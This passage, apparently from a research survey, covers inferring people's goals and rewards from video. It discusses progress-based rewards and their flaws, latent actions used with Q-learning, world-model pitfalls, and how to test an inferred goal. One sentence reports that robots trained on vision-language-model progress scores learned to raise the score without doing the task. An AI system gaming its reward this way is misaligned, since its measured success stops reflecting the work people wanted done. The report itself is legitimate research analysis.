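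Time is a poorer guide to what ordinary people want. If the woman waits nine minutes for the lift and rides for one, waiting accounts for 90% of her "progress". A dropped cup, a detour and a habitual glance at a phone also count as progress if they happen in the expert videos. Another problem is that the same position can occur at different stages of a task. In an example from *TimeRewarder*, a hand looks the same when it reaches to open a drawer, four steps from the end, as when it withdraws, one step from the end. A model given only single frames learns to predict the average, 2.5 steps. The frame before the withdrawal is two steps from the end, so the model counts withdrawing the hand as negative progress. Giving the model several past frames could fix this.

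*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same weakness in many progress rewards, since waiting, searching and careful alignment all take time but advance the task at very different rates. Value-order correlation, a common test of whether later frames get higher values, doesn't detect this weakness. *TimeRewarder* scored well on this test. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of it to 27 other evaluators, and a control that ignored the video and reported only the elapsed time beat them all with a perfect score.

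Liang and colleagues also labelled what had been achieved at each moment in 1,117 videos of real robots. No evaluator reliably noticed when progress was lost. General-purpose vision-language models noticed when a robot dropped an object much more often than when it put one in the wrong place. A misplaced object looks like progress unless one checks the instructions, which an observer trying to infer a goal does not have.

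More careful labels can help. *SARM* (2025) ties progress to annotated stages of a task instead of to the time elapsed in the whole recording. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) marks drops and failed grasps, so the target progress value falls after a mistake and rises again as the robot recovers. Detours are still hard to label because, as *ProgressFlip* (2026) points out, they undo progress at unpredictable rates, so giving them all the same negative value produces contradictory labels. But labeling a drop as a mistake requires knowing the goal, since a man may let a plate fall because he is clumsy or because he is angry.

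### Combining outcomes with latent actions

The methods differ most in where they get their alternatives, meaning what else the person could have done.

| Method | Needs besides the video | Source of the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Path reasoning | Object tracking and a list of possible goals | A planner |
| Intention-conditioned values | A list of possible goals | Other steps in the footage |
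| Video likelihood | Confidence that the behaviour is expert | None |
| Progress between frames | Clips that end at the goal | None |
| Latent actions with inverse reinforcement learning | A behavioural model and, usually, labels to check the codes | The codes and the world model |

Latent actions could supply the alternatives that outcome-based methods lack. In *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-only Experience*, Chang, Gupta and Gupta (2022) show when this would work. They infer discrete latent actions from state-only recordings and use them in Q-learning, a standard method for estimating $Q^*$. They prove that the latent actions give every state the same optimal value as the true actions do if, in each state, every latent action has the same effect as some true action and every true action has the same effect as at least one latent action.

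The conditions allow duplicate codes and codes that change meaning from one state to another. Splitting the stairs into two codes halved the woman's inferred preference under Boltzmann rationality, because the Boltzmann formula adds up all the options. An optimal agent considers only the best option, and a duplicate doesn't change which one that is. So these two mismatches, which can otherwise corrupt reward inference, are harmless for someone who acts optimally and cares only about states. The conditions still fail if one code merges actions with different effects, if an action has no code, or if a code represents a bus arriving by itself.

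In a small grid world, Chang and colleagues split each action into four separate labels and still recovered the right values. Replacing half the labels with random ones distorted the values, and giving every step the same label produced the value of the demonstrator's own policy instead of the best policy. When they inferred latent actions from images of realistic buildings, the resulting values had a rank correlation of 0.93 with values learned from true actions, compared with 0.64 when every step had the same label.

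These experiments took the rewards as given. To infer a goal, an observer could repeat the calculation for each candidate goal and find the one that makes the observed route look most efficient. This would extend the reasoning about the cracker box to scenes without a hand-built planner, but it would depend heavily on the world model. Some latent-action world models remove obstacles that block a movement. If such a model let the bowl pass through the cracker box, the box would no longer seem to be in the way, and the observer would conclude that the person wanted the box in storage.

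Training the world model on recorded actions would make it more reliable, but wouldn't always reveal what the person in a video did. In *Action Inference by Maximising Evidence*, Zhang, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues (2023) train a world model on an agent's own recorded actions, then use it to find actions that would reproduce a demonstration. These may differ from the actions the demonstrator took. When someone pushes against a wall, for example, video doesn't show how hard they push, so that information is lost, as was the difference between the two grips on a cup.

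### Training a robot and describing a person

*TimeRewarder* probably beat the simulator's hand-designed reward because it gave more guidance before the robot touched the object. Success was defined the same way in both cases, so *TimeRewarder* didn't describe the task any better. Reward shaping can similarly speed up learning a great deal without changing the best policy.

Good training results are therefore weak evidence about a person's goal. A reward can also fail as a training signal because it is too easy to satisfy. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), robots trained on progress scores from general-purpose vision-language models often learned to raise the score without doing the task.

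We can better test an inferred goal by checking whether it predicts what the person would do in different circumstances. Someone who moved a box only to clear a path should leave it alone when the path is already clear. Huang and colleagues showed their system a video in which a person moved a sugar box aside to cook spam. They gave the inferred goal to a robot in a real kitchen, where the sugar box wasn't in the way, and the robot cooked the spam without touching the box.
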